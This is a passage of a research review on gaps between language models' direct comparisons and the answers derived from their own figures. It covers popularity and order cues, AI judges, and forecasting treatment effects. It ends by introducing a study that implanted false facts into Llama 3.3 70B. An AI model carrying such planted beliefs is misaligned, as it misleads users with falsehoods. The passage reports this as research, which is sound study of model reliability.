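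To separate the two, Lehmann and colleagues sorted the comparisons by whether the larger entry is the more popular one, whether it comes first in the prompt, whether it is more closely associated with words for "large", and whether the model's own figures put it ahead. They kept the same number of comparisons from each of the 16 possible combinations. In this subset, picking the more popular entry gives the right answer exactly half the time, whatever the values of the other three features.

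Balancing the subset this way shrinks it, because the rarest combination limits how many comparisons can stay. For eight of the ten models, fewer than 100 of about 4,700 country comparisons remained. The subset is also built so that the model's figures are right only half the time, which means it can't be used to measure how often shortcuts mislead people in ordinary use.

The researchers measured each cue's influence with a *risk ratio*, which is the model's accuracy when the cue favors the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue favors the wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time when the longer river is more famous and 50% when it isn't, the ratio for fame is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference.

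Order had the largest effect of the three cues in every model. The ratio for order was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, meaning the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entry was in the position the model favored. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own figures grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. But ratios from different models aren't directly comparable, because a gain of ten percentage points produces a ratio of 1.2 for a model that starts at 50% and only about 1.13 for one that starts at 80%.

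The evidence on order is also the most secure, because the researchers swapped the two names and changed nothing else. They couldn't change how famous a river is, so something they didn't measure, such as how often the river appears in lists of long rivers, might affect both its fame and the model's answer. They calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain away the effects of popularity and word association if it were linked to both the cue and correct answers by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.6. To explain away the effect of order in Qwen3-1.7B, that factor would have to be 3.28.

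The order of the two names is the cue that looks least like attribute substitution. In attribute substitution, a model might answer an easier question, such as "Which river have I read more about?", in place of "Which river is longer?" A preference for the first name doesn't answer any question about rivers and is closer to a response habit, so a researcher who finds a large order effect should average over both orders before looking for substitution.

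Fame may matter more in comparisons than in numerical answers. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged how popular various things were. The frequency of names in the training data correlated more strongly with the models' pairwise comparisons (average rank correlation 0.74) than with their numerical scores (0.61). The difference was smaller for a more capable model (0.80 and 0.75). These questions were about popularity itself, so the result doesn't show that popularity affects answers about length.

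### Predicting answers from cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues next tried to predict each model's choices without using any of its figures. They used a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of one of two outcomes. It received two facts about each pair: which entry was more popular, and which was more closely associated with words for "large". Because it predicted which position the model would choose, it could also learn any preference the model had for the first or second position. They fitted it on some of the model's answers and tested it on others.

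On average, the cue-based predictor was right 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. It was more accurate than a prediction based on the model's own figures for the smallest models, but slightly less accurate for larger ones. Its lowest score, 59%, was for Llama3-1B. That model's figures predicted its answers even less well, so neither the figures nor cues such as fame and order explain most of its answers.

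Each of the model's answers falls into one of four cases, depending on which of the two predictions it matches, if any. Suppose that a model gives 350 km as the length of the Thames and 1,100 km for the Vychegda, a little-known river in northern Russia. By these figures, the Vychegda is longer. Suppose also that the predictor has learned that this model tends to choose famous names and, even more strongly, whichever name comes first. When the Thames comes first, its prediction is "the Thames", since both cues favor that answer. When the Vychegda comes first, its prediction is "the Vychegda", because position outweighs fame.

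| First name in the prompt | Cues predict | Figures predict | Model answers | What the answer fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thames | Thames | Vychegda | Vychegda | Figures only |
| Vychegda | Vychegda | Vychegda | Vychegda | Figures and cues |
| Thames | Thames | Vychegda | Thames | Cues only |
| Vychegda | Vychegda | Vychegda | Thames | Neither |

The smallest models gave more answers that fitted only the cues than answers that fitted only their figures, while the largest models did the opposite. Answers that fitted only the figures were usually correct, and those that fitted only the cues were usually wrong. This explains the results for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which had good figures but often followed the cues when the two conflicted.

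Few answers fitted neither prediction. Lehmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the models seldom rely on anything else, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because each question has only two possible answers. If the two predictions were independent coin flips, at least one would still match the model's answer 75% of the time.

When the figures and the cues agree, it's impossible to tell from the answer which one the model followed. The researchers therefore swapped the order of the names in these prompts and asked again. If the cue prediction changed with the order but the model's answer didn't, the answer was probably based on the figures. About 30% of the ambiguous answers passed this test, in both small and large models. Small and mid-sized models often changed their answer with the order, while larger models did so less often. Some answers may have passed only because the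 comparison was easy enough to get right with a rough idea of the two sizes.

### When a shortcut is sensible

Following a cue can make a model more accurate. Suppose a model knows so little about minor rivers that the lengths it gives rank only 55% of pairs correctly. If the better-known river is longer in 61% of pairs, the model will do better by choosing the better-known one.

Lehmann and colleagues found that the larger models behaved roughly as if they relied more on their figures when those figures were a better guide to the answer. The researchers compared answers that fitted only the figures with answers that fitted only the cues. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the two figures were about 0.79 standard deviations further apart when the answer fitted the figures. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only 0.04. Answers that fitted the cues also tended to involve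 figures that were less accurate and that changed more when the question was reworded, again mostly in the larger models. This selectivity helps explain why larger models compared entries better even when their figures were no more accurate.

A model that picks the more famous river as the longer one may be using fame as evidence about length, or it may have substituted a different question, which river is more famous. A single answer can't distinguish the two. But a model that uses fame as evidence should stop relying on it when it has good figures of its own, as the larger models tended to do. The smallest models relied on cues about as much whether their figures were good or bad, so the case for substitution is stronger for them.

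### Reasoning before the answer

When the three Qwen3 models in the study wrote out their reasoning before answering, their pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and their internal consistency rose by almost as much. All three cues then had a negligible influence on the two larger models, but order still had a strong effect on the smallest.

The model did not become almost perfectly consistent when it reasoned, although recalling both figures and comparing them might be expected to have that effect. The written reasoning shows why. Sometimes the model chose an answer before giving any figures, and the figures that followed only supported it. At other times it skipped the reasoning altogether, or recalled figures that differed from the ones it gave when asked separately.

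For example, the researchers asked Qwen3-32B whether the Breg or the Krka was shorter. Its reasoning included estimates of about 30 km for the Breg and 70 km for the Krka, some back-and-forth, and an argument that a river famous for its waterfalls was likely to be the longer one. It correctly answered "Breg" (the true lengths are 49 and 73 km). But when asked for the lengths separately, without reasoning, it had given 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which would make the Krka shorter. The study therefore counts the answer as inconsistent, even though it was correct and based partly on sensible figures.

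Cases like this show that some of the remaining inconsistency comes from the experiment's design. The researchers let the model reason when it answered directly, but not when it gave the figures. Allowing reasoning both times would show how much inconsistency remains when the model has the same chance to recall the figures each time.

### When both quantities are in the question

A model can get a comparison wrong because it recalls a quantity poorly, as with the figure of 120 km for the Breg. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) removes recall from the task by putting both quantities in the question, as in "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The paper tests seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on lengths and weights in metric and imperial units.

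They measured how close each comparison was with a margin:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units on a common scale, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with unit sizes in metres, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. A negative margin means the second quantity is larger, and a margin near zero means the two are nearly equal. A margin of 0.2 or −0.2 means one quantity is about 1.6 times the other.

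Qwen3-4B-Base made no errors when one quantity was at least ten times the other, but many when they were close.

| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

Any imprecise method of comparison would do worse near a tie, so the accuracy figures don't show how the model compared the quantities. To find out, Sasaki and colleagues fitted *surrogate models*, simple regressions that predict how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other. They measured this preference as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the tokens in the two answers. Each surrogate used a different set of predictors, and the researchers compared how much of the variation in preference each one explained on new examples.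 These are the results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, with margins between −0.2 and 0.2 counted as near ties.

| Predictors | Variation explained, all examples | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Size of the difference in numbers and in units | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Direction of the difference in numbers and in units | 0.82 | 0.76 |

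The predictors in the bottom row record only which number is larger and which unit is larger. When 110 cm is compared with either 1.2 m or 1 m, the first quantity has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. But 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and longer than 1 m, so a model that used only these two predictors would give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong.

Part of the contrast near ties is expected, because the true margin hardly varies there and so can't explain much variation. But a model that compared the quantities properly should also have only weak preferences when they were nearly equal, or preferences that switched sides at the tie. Instead, the preferences varied a good deal, and the two directions predicted most of that variation. The evidence for crude cues is weaker away from ties. When Sasaki and colleagues let each predictor have a curved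 relationship with the preference, the true margin predicted the preference best over all examples, though still poorly near ties.

While a model was processing one question, the researchers then replaced the part of its internal activity that seemed to carry the difference between the numbers with the corresponding part from a second question. They did the same for the units, using a third question. Suppose the second question compares the numbers 500 and 5, a difference of 2 in base-10 logarithms, and the third compares millimetres with metres, a difference of −3. The total is −1, so the model should choose the second quantity, whatever the original question was.

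In Qwen3-4B-Base, the answer matched this kind of prediction about 89% of the time, averaged over three of the model's layers. When the researchers instead swapped the parts that seemed to represent each whole length on a common scale, the answer matched 81% of the time. Replacing randomly chosen parts gave results close to the 50% expected by chance.

The interventions are causal evidence that the model keeps the numbers and the units partly separate and combines their differences. The evidence that it combines them crudely comes from the surrogate models. The interventions alone don't show that the method is a shortcut, because adding the two differences exactly would give the true margin. Alternative accounts also did much better than chance in the interventions, so the model may represent the lengths in more than one way.

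The order of the two quantities mattered little here. When the researchers swapped them, Qwen3-4B-Base picked the same quantity 94% of the time. They measured only short answers given without reasoning, but they also published a few examples in which a Qwen3 model trained to reason converted the units explicitly. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

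### Running the trend-and-level regression on a model

Fame and order are natural cues to check when a question asks which of two things is larger. When it asks how something has changed, the obvious suspect is the current level. The regression that Comerford and Soll used on survey respondents can test for this in a model too:

D = a + b × (t2 − t1) + c × (t1 + t2)/2

As before, D is the direct judgment, and t1 and t2 are the levels for the earlier and later dates. For a coherent model, b = 1 and c = 0. In the surveys, c was positive for people, which suggests that the level influenced their judgments of change.

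In this invented data set, each row is a country. The figures come from a model's answers about that country's unemployment rate, averaged over repeated and reworded questions in separate conversations.

| A year ago (%) | Now (%) | Derived change | Average level | Direct judgment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | +2 | 4 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 7 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
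| 8 | 6 | −2 | 7 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 9 | 11 | +2 | 10 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 9 | −2 | 10 | +0.3 | +2.3 |

The gaps are largest where unemployment is low and rising or high and falling, and close to zero where it is low and falling or high and rising. Someone who checked only the directions and the average gap might miss this pattern and conclude that the model was doing fairly well, because only the last direct judgment has the wrong direction and the average gap is just 0.15 points.

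The derived change and the average level are uncorrelated in this data set, so we can calculate the coefficients from simple averages. The direct judgments average +1.1 for the three countries where unemployment rose and −0.8 for the three where it fell. That is a difference of 1.9 for a 4-point difference in the derived change, so b = 1.9/4 = 0.475. The direct judgments average −0.85 for the two countries with an average level of 4 and +1.15 for the two with an average level of 10. That is a difference of 2.0 for a 6-point difference in the average level, so c = 2.0/6 = 0.33. The constant, a, is −2.18.

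The coefficients are 0.64 for the current rate and −0.31 for last year's rate, so last year's rate counts only about half as much as the current rate.

The current rate also predicts the direct judgments better than the change derived from the model's own numbers does. It alone explains 79% of the variation in the judgments, while the derived change explains 57%. Some correlation with the current rate would be normal, because the current rate is used to calculate the change. But if the direct judgments had equaled the derived changes in all six countries, the current rate would have explained only 14% of their variation.

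A real test needs far more than six countries. Asking about the same country 50 times makes its averages more precise but doesn't add another country. The researcher should also choose countries so that the change and the level are nearly uncorrelated, as they are here. Otherwise, errors in the levels can produce a false c.

Even with good data, a positive c would show only a correlation. High unemployment attracts gloomy news coverage, for example, and the model might be responding to the coverage rather than the level. One way to check is to write reports about fictional countries that differ only in their figures, such as 3% rising to 5% in one and 9% rising to 11% in another. If the model reports a bigger rise in the second country, the level must have caused the difference. But this test, like the experiments with units, puts the figures in the prompt, so it measures only how the model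 compares them.

No published study appears to have run this regression on a language model's own levels and direct judgments. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) comes close, but its levels came from people's survey forecasts rather than from the model. It used a small model to judge whether news articles implied an increase or a decrease in each of 14 economic quantities, and correlated the results with both the level and the revision of the survey forecasts.

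In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a chart of a stock's prices or returns over the past year and asked it to forecast either next month's price or next month's return. Across about 500 combinations of stock and month, the two questions led to much the same forecast on average. The type of chart mattered more. Forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher when the chart showed past returns instead of past prices. In a study by Glaser and colleagues, both the question and the chart affected human investors' forecasts, and charts of returns made the investors less optimistic.

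The price and return questions gave matching answers on average, which shows that asking about levels and asking about changes doesn't always produce different results. This agreement may have been easy to achieve, since the prompt gave the current price and the model could convert one answer into the other. The answers for individual stocks could also differ in ways that cancel out in the averages.

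Chen and colleagues also ran regressions, but on past returns instead of the model's own levels, and found that GPT-4o was more likely to predict a rising market if recent returns had been high. To see whether the model used this cue only when the cue was useful, they simulated series in which high returns tended to persist and others in which they tended to reverse. The weight on the latest return was 6.6 in the most persistent series and 5.9 in the series with the strongest reversals, so the model followed the recent trend almost regardless of whether the data justified it. Varying a cue's usefulness is a good test for a shortcut, because a model that weighs evidence sensibly should rely on a cue less when the cue stops being useful.

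### Evidence from stronger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Lehmann and colleagues' full experiment on the strongest models. Two studies from August 2026 each cover part of it. One looks for gaps but doesn't test cues, and the other tests fame but doesn't ask for levels.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model says the person would pay at most $400 for flight A, listed at $300, and $450 for flight B, listed at $380. Flight A then leaves the person $100 better off and flight B $70, so B would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. The researchers also asked directly how much B's price would have to change. They asked each question 15 times in separate conversations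 and compared the averages for 48 pairs of offers.

| Model | Pairs with a significant gap | Pairs where the two methods favor opposite offers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41 (85%) | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 (83%) | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37 (77%) | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 (88%) | 5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 (65%) | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 20 (42%) | 1 |

Chance would produce only two or three significant gaps among 48 pairs, so it can't explain these results. Qwen's lower count may reflect noisier answers, which make gaps harder to detect, rather than greater coherence. Its answers about hotels were the least coherent of any model's.

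Ford and colleagues used one wording for each type of question, so the gaps might still shrink with rewording. They also didn't test what caused the gaps. The listed prices may act as anchors, because they appear in the direct question but not in the separate ones. The questions are about an imaginary customer, so there is no correct answer to compare with. The study shows that fairly recent frontier models can have large, repeatable gaps in judgments of value, but this may not carry over to questions of fact.

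*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests how the fame of the wrong options affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It uses several versions of the same questions, including one where every wrong option is more famous than the right answer and one where every wrong option is less famous. On 874 questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 58.7% right when the wrong options were more famous and 67.3% when they were less famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.4% and 64.6%, respectively.

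The changes in accuracy are better evidence than the strong correlation between choosing a famous option and being wrong, which the paper emphasizes more. When every wrong option is more famous than the right one, any error counts as choosing a famous option, so much of that correlation results from the test's design. The changes in accuracy are less uniform. Llama-3-8B scored 45.5% with famous wrong options and 44.9% with obscure ones, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.0% and 41.8%. Fame made no clear difference to these two small models, although it seems to have misled the stronger ones. The versions also used different wrong answers, which may have differed in plausibility as well as fame.

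A model may not reliably report what its answer was based on, though asking it would be much simpler. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models, including GPT-5-mini, choose between two options that differed on four attributes, such as the safety and efficacy of two drugs. A regression on the attributes correctly predicted 80% of the choices in new cases. The attribute that the models named as most important matched the regression's 61% of the time. Random naming would match about 25% of the time, so the stated reasons carried some information. The regression may also have picked the wrong attribute in some cases, but a researcher who relied on the models' explanations would often have looked for the wrong cue.

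## Deciding which of the two answers to trust

Even if a model's direct judgment follows a shortcut, its derived quantity may still be wrong. The derived answers were more accurate in Comerford and Soll's surveys, and so were the rankings that Lehmann and colleagues worked out from their models' figures. In Potash's puzzles, though, the direct answer was more accurate for some models and the derived answer for others. Neither method is better in general, because subtracting one level from another can remove errors or add to them.

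### When errors cancel

Suppose a model estimates a politician's approval rating a year ago and today, and we subtract the first estimate from the second to get the change. If both estimates are 10 points too high, the errors cancel and the change is right. If the first is 10 points too low and the second is 10 points too high, the change is off by 20 points.

Over many politicians, the accuracy of the derived change depends on how closely the two errors go together. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the typical errors (standard deviations) in the earlier and later levels, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. If the errors average zero, then

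variance of the error in the derived change = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

The first two terms add up the errors in the levels, and the last subtracts the part they share. With a typical error of 10 points on each level, the variance is 200 × (1 − ρ). The typical error in the change is the square root of that variance.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical error in the derived change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
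| 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 12.6 |
| −1 | 20 |

If the model's direct judgments are typically off by 8 points, the derived change is more accurate than the direct one when the errors correlate at 0.8 and less accurate when they correlate at 0.2. The two answers are equally accurate at a correlation of 0.68.

A high correlation between the errors in the two levels doesn't help much if one level is far less accurate than the other. If the estimate for last year is typically off by 14 points and the estimate for today by 4, the change calculated from them is typically off by at least 10, even if the errors are perfectly correlated.

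Direct judgments can also draw on information that the levels lack. A model's training data may repeat many times that a politician's approval rose by four points without giving either rating. The model's direct judgment of the change would then be based on that data, while its levels for the two ratings would be guesses.

### Single scores and direct comparisons in AI judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. The judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. The difference between two separate scores is a derived quantity and the pick is a direct judgment, so researchers who collect both are running the paired test.

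Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, had judges score answers from 1 to 5 and also choose between pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. They recorded a tie if the verdict changed with the order. They counted a conflict whenever the choice didn't match the scores, including when the scores were equal but the judge picked a winner. By this measure, Llama-3.1-70B contradicted itself on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%.

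Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the five-point scale, since two answers of different quality can both get a 4. They propose having the judge score on a 100-point scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, instead of taking a single score. In one of their examples on the five-point scale, a judge gave a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4. The usual method would record a 3, but the weighted average is 3.38, which distinguishes this answer from one where the judge put nearly all the probability on 3.

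The remedy cut conflicts to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o, so coarse scores explain only part of the disagreement. The remedy improved consistency more than accuracy. Llama's new scores were closer than its old ones to the human-checked reference scores in 52% to 55% of cases, depending on the scale.

Landesberg (March 2026) found in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that a judge given a finer scale may not use it. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. When it scored answers one at a time, 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly.

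GPT-5's direct comparisons captured differences that its scores missed. Its scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference ratings favored one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it almost always picked a winner, and was right 78.5% of the time. A derived difference of zero may therefore mean only that the scale was too coarse to show a difference.

Landesberg measured the practical value of each method by its *recovery*, which is 0% for choosing at random and 100% for always choosing the best answer. Direct comparison had much higher recovery when there were two answers to choose from, but lower recovery in two small tests with four answers.

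| Judge and task | Recovery from single scores | Recovery from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, two answers, 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5, four answers, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, four answers, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |

The middle row is weak evidence that scores are better for larger sets, because its sample of 40 prompts may be unrepresentative. In the main test, which covered 5,000 prompts with four answers each, GPT-5's single scores had a recovery of only 21.0%. The 40-prompt test also had four answers per prompt, but its figure was almost four times as high. The smaller test does show that direct comparison isn't always better.

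The main test also shows why accurate levels don't guarantee accurate differences. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, and GPT-5's scores partly distinguished these prompts. That doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Likewise, a model's population estimates can correlate very well with the true figures because they separate large cities from small ones, even if the model has no information about which cities are growing.

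A direct comparison can also seem more informative than it is. The judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* picked winners between answers that they scored almost equally, and on average 13.6% of their verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance, on average, of matching the majority verdict from 50 repetitions. Even the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning.

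### Contradictions about near ties

Unstable verdicts matter less when the two things are nearly equal. In September 2026, Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explained this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. Each item i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers i to j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If two items' strengths differ by 0.1, the judge prefers the stronger item only 52.5% of the time, so a reversal is nearly as likely as not. If they differ by 3, it does so 95% of the time, and a reversal is a real mistake.

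Brocai and Becker tested six small models on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty and 200 student essays with human grades. The models compared each pair in both orders. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 66% of the quarter of pairs that were closest together and 96% of the quarter that were furthest apart.

A model could be very inconsistent and still produce a useful ranking. Gemma-3-4B chose the same school text in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but the rankings built from their choices matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs, but only 0.25 with consistency on the closest pairs. These two correlations are imprecise because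 they come from the same six models, each tested on two datasets.

When choosing between direct and derived answers, a researcher should give more weight to contradictions about large differences. Suppose a model answers that river A is longer than river B, but gives their lengths as 500 and 502 km. That contradiction is little evidence about the reliability of either method. If the lengths it gives are 500 and 1,500 km, at least one method has produced a badly wrong answer. But someone who needs to know whether unemployment rose by 0.1 points can't ignore near ties, and may have to accept that neither answer is reliable enough.

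### Belief or familiarity?

A researcher might want to know which answer better reflects what the model believes, rather than which is closer to the truth. On that question, a May 2026 study of popularity judgments seems at first to favor direct comparison.

*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* used the OLMo models, whose training data are public, so the researchers could count how often each name appeared in the data. The models scored the popularity of people, places, organizations, artworks and products from 0 to 1,000, and also compared them in pairs. The comparisons correlated more strongly with the counts than the scores did. Among the names that appeared most often, the larger model's comparisons had an average correlation of 0.51 with the counts, compared with 0.36 for its scores.

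However, the comparisons had two advantages over the scores. Each score was the average of three answers, while a name's place in the comparison ranking depended on about 1,200, because the model compared it three times with each of 399 others. Averaging that many answers removes far more noise. The model was also asked to justify each comparison briefly, but was told not to explain its scores. A fairer test would use the same number of answers and the same instructions about reasoning for both methods.

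Even if the advantage survived a fairer test, it would be better evidence of familiarity than of belief. If the model picked whichever item appeared more often in its training text, its comparisons would track the counts closely, just as they would if it had a well-founded belief about popularity. The two explanations are hard to separate here because popular things appear more often in text. The counts had an average correlation of 0.76 with Wikipedia page views.

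The paper concludes that the models' judgments follow training exposure more closely than real-world popularity. But it reports only correlations with exposure, and none between the models' answers and page views. To separate familiarity from belief, researchers could choose names that appear often in text but get few page views, and names with the opposite pattern. They could also ask about something other than popularity, such as river length. If a model's direct comparisons also followed exposure while its separate figures followed the true lengths, the comparisons would be measuring familiarity, and the figures would be the better guide to the model's beliefs about length.

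### Predicting the effects of experiments

Researchers face the same choice when they use a language model to predict the result of an experiment. They can ask how people would respond with and without some treatment, then subtract, or ask for the effect of the treatment directly.

Li and Ji (2026) tested the first approach in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small models predicted each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to do a tree-planting task, on scales from 0 to 100. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two ordinary regressions.

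| Method | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were 2.1 times as large. Individual answers are hard for any method to predict, because people with similar profiles answer differently. Most of those differences average out within a group, and a treatment effect is a difference between group averages. A method's error on individual answers is therefore a poor guide to its error on treatment effects.

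The prompt that best predicted individual answers, which showed the model real answers from similar people, increased the error about effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about tree planting, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that made the model reason through a theory of environmental behavior reduced this error in 8 of 9 combinations, but it didn't consistently improve the individual predictions.

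The reverse can happen too. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that two samples can show much the same average effect even if their members answer very differently. A model that overestimated everyone's enthusiasm by 20 points, with or without the treatment, would still get the effect right.

In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (January 2026), Gao, Han and Liang proposed asking for the effect directly. Their sample prompt describes a 37-year-old man in Tennessee and asks how receiving public health insurance would change his number of doctor visits. They note that the errors in the two levels set only an upper limit on the error in their difference, whose mean squared error can be at most twice the sum of the levels' mean squared errors. If each level is off by 10 points, the difference can be off by up to 20, as in the bottom row of the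 table on approval ratings.

Such an answer is hard to score because nobody can observe the same man both with and without insurance. Gao and colleagues use a standard statistical solution. In a trial that gives insurance to half the participants at random, the researcher multiplies each insured person's number of visits by 2 and each uninsured person's by −2. If similar people average 4 visits with insurance and 3 without, the adjusted numbers average (8 − 6)/2 = 1, which is the true effect. The researcher can therefore compare predictions with the adjusted numbers. Gao and colleagues describe this method but didn't test whether direct questions give better predictions.

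Early results for direct questions were poor. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had agents powered by GPT-4 act out a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction, and measured how 12 possible causes affected the outcomes. They then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the effects. It got the direction right for 10 of the 12, but its predictions averaged 13.2 times the simulated effects, or 5.3 times with the most extreme prediction excluded.

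These figures compare two outputs of the same model, so they don't show which was closer to how people behave. The auction offers a more independent standard, because economic theory predicts that the price will be near the second-highest bidder's limit. The simulated prices typically differed from the theoretical price by about $11, and GPT-4's direct predictions by about $94. By this standard, the simulation was much more accurate than the direct predictions, at least for the auction.

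Direct predictions have since become much better. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the effects. GPT-6 Astra's median error on 862 questions was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers. Its mean squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect. Predictions 13 times too large would have done far worse than predicting no effect, so GPT-4's exaggeration in 2024 is no reason to distrust direct forecasts from current models.

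Vivalt's results don't show that asking directly is better than asking for levels, though. None of these four studies asked the same model both ways about the same experiments and compared both answers with human results.

### A decision procedure

If true answers are available for similar questions, the researcher should use them to choose between the two routes. This means asking the model both ways about perhaps 100 cases with known outcomes, calculating the mean squared error of each route, and using the more accurate one for the remaining questions. A small lead isn't enough, since a derived answer that is closer in 60 cases out of 100 is barely distinguishable from an even split. Each model and type of question should be tested separately, because the better route can differ between them. If the aim is to forecast, the known outcomes should date from after the model's training, as Vivalt's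 did, so that the model can't have memorized them.

If there are no known outcomes for the exact question, Li and Ji recommend using results from similar experiments or running a pilot study with real people. When neither is possible, a researcher can look at how the answers behave.

| Check | How to run it | How to use the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Reword both level questions in the same ways and see whether the levels rise and fall together | If they do, more of the error cancels, which favors the derived answer |
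| Coarse scale | Count how many different values the model uses and how often the levels tie | If ties are common, average repeated answers or prefer the direct comparison |
| Near ties | Compare the derived difference with its variation across repetitions | If the difference is no larger than the variation, treat the case as undecided |
| Stability | Repeat the direct question with new wording and with the names in the other order | If the verdict keeps changing, prefer the derived answer, provided it is stable |

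We can check for shared error using the formula for approval ratings. Suppose rewording makes each level vary by about 3 points. If the derived change varies by about 4.2 points, the two levels vary independently, and subtracting them increases the variation. If it varies by only 1 point, nearly all the variation cancels. But this check detects only errors that change with the wording. A model that always puts last year's approval 10 points too low will pass the check and still get the change wrong.

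When a model's scores are coarse, averaging several scores for each answer can help, and it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that GPT-5's top score was a tie 99% of the time when it scored each answer once, and 29% of the time when he averaged five scores. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, gave most of the improvement with fewer than half as many requests.

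When the checks don't favor either route, averaging the two answers may be better than choosing between them. In the approval example, averaging a direct judgment with a typical error of 8 points and a derived change with a typical error of 6.3 would give an error of about 5.1 if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be off by about 6.2, barely better than the derived change alone. Averaging also makes little sense when the two answers are far apart and a shortcut probably explains one of them. The researcher should then report both answers and the gap, and leave the question open until there is an outcome to compare them with.

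## Testing whether disagreement marks a shallow belief

A persistent gap between a model's two answers is one sign of a shallow belief. The other signs are that the model doesn't apply the answer to related questions, abandons it when challenged, or doesn't act on it. If gaps usually came with these other failures, the paired test would be an easy way to find shallow beliefs. No published study appears to have checked whether they do, but researchers have measured each of the other signs, and some of their tests are similar to comparing formats.

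### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs they had created themselves. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, usually one at a time, and then measured how deeply it believed them.

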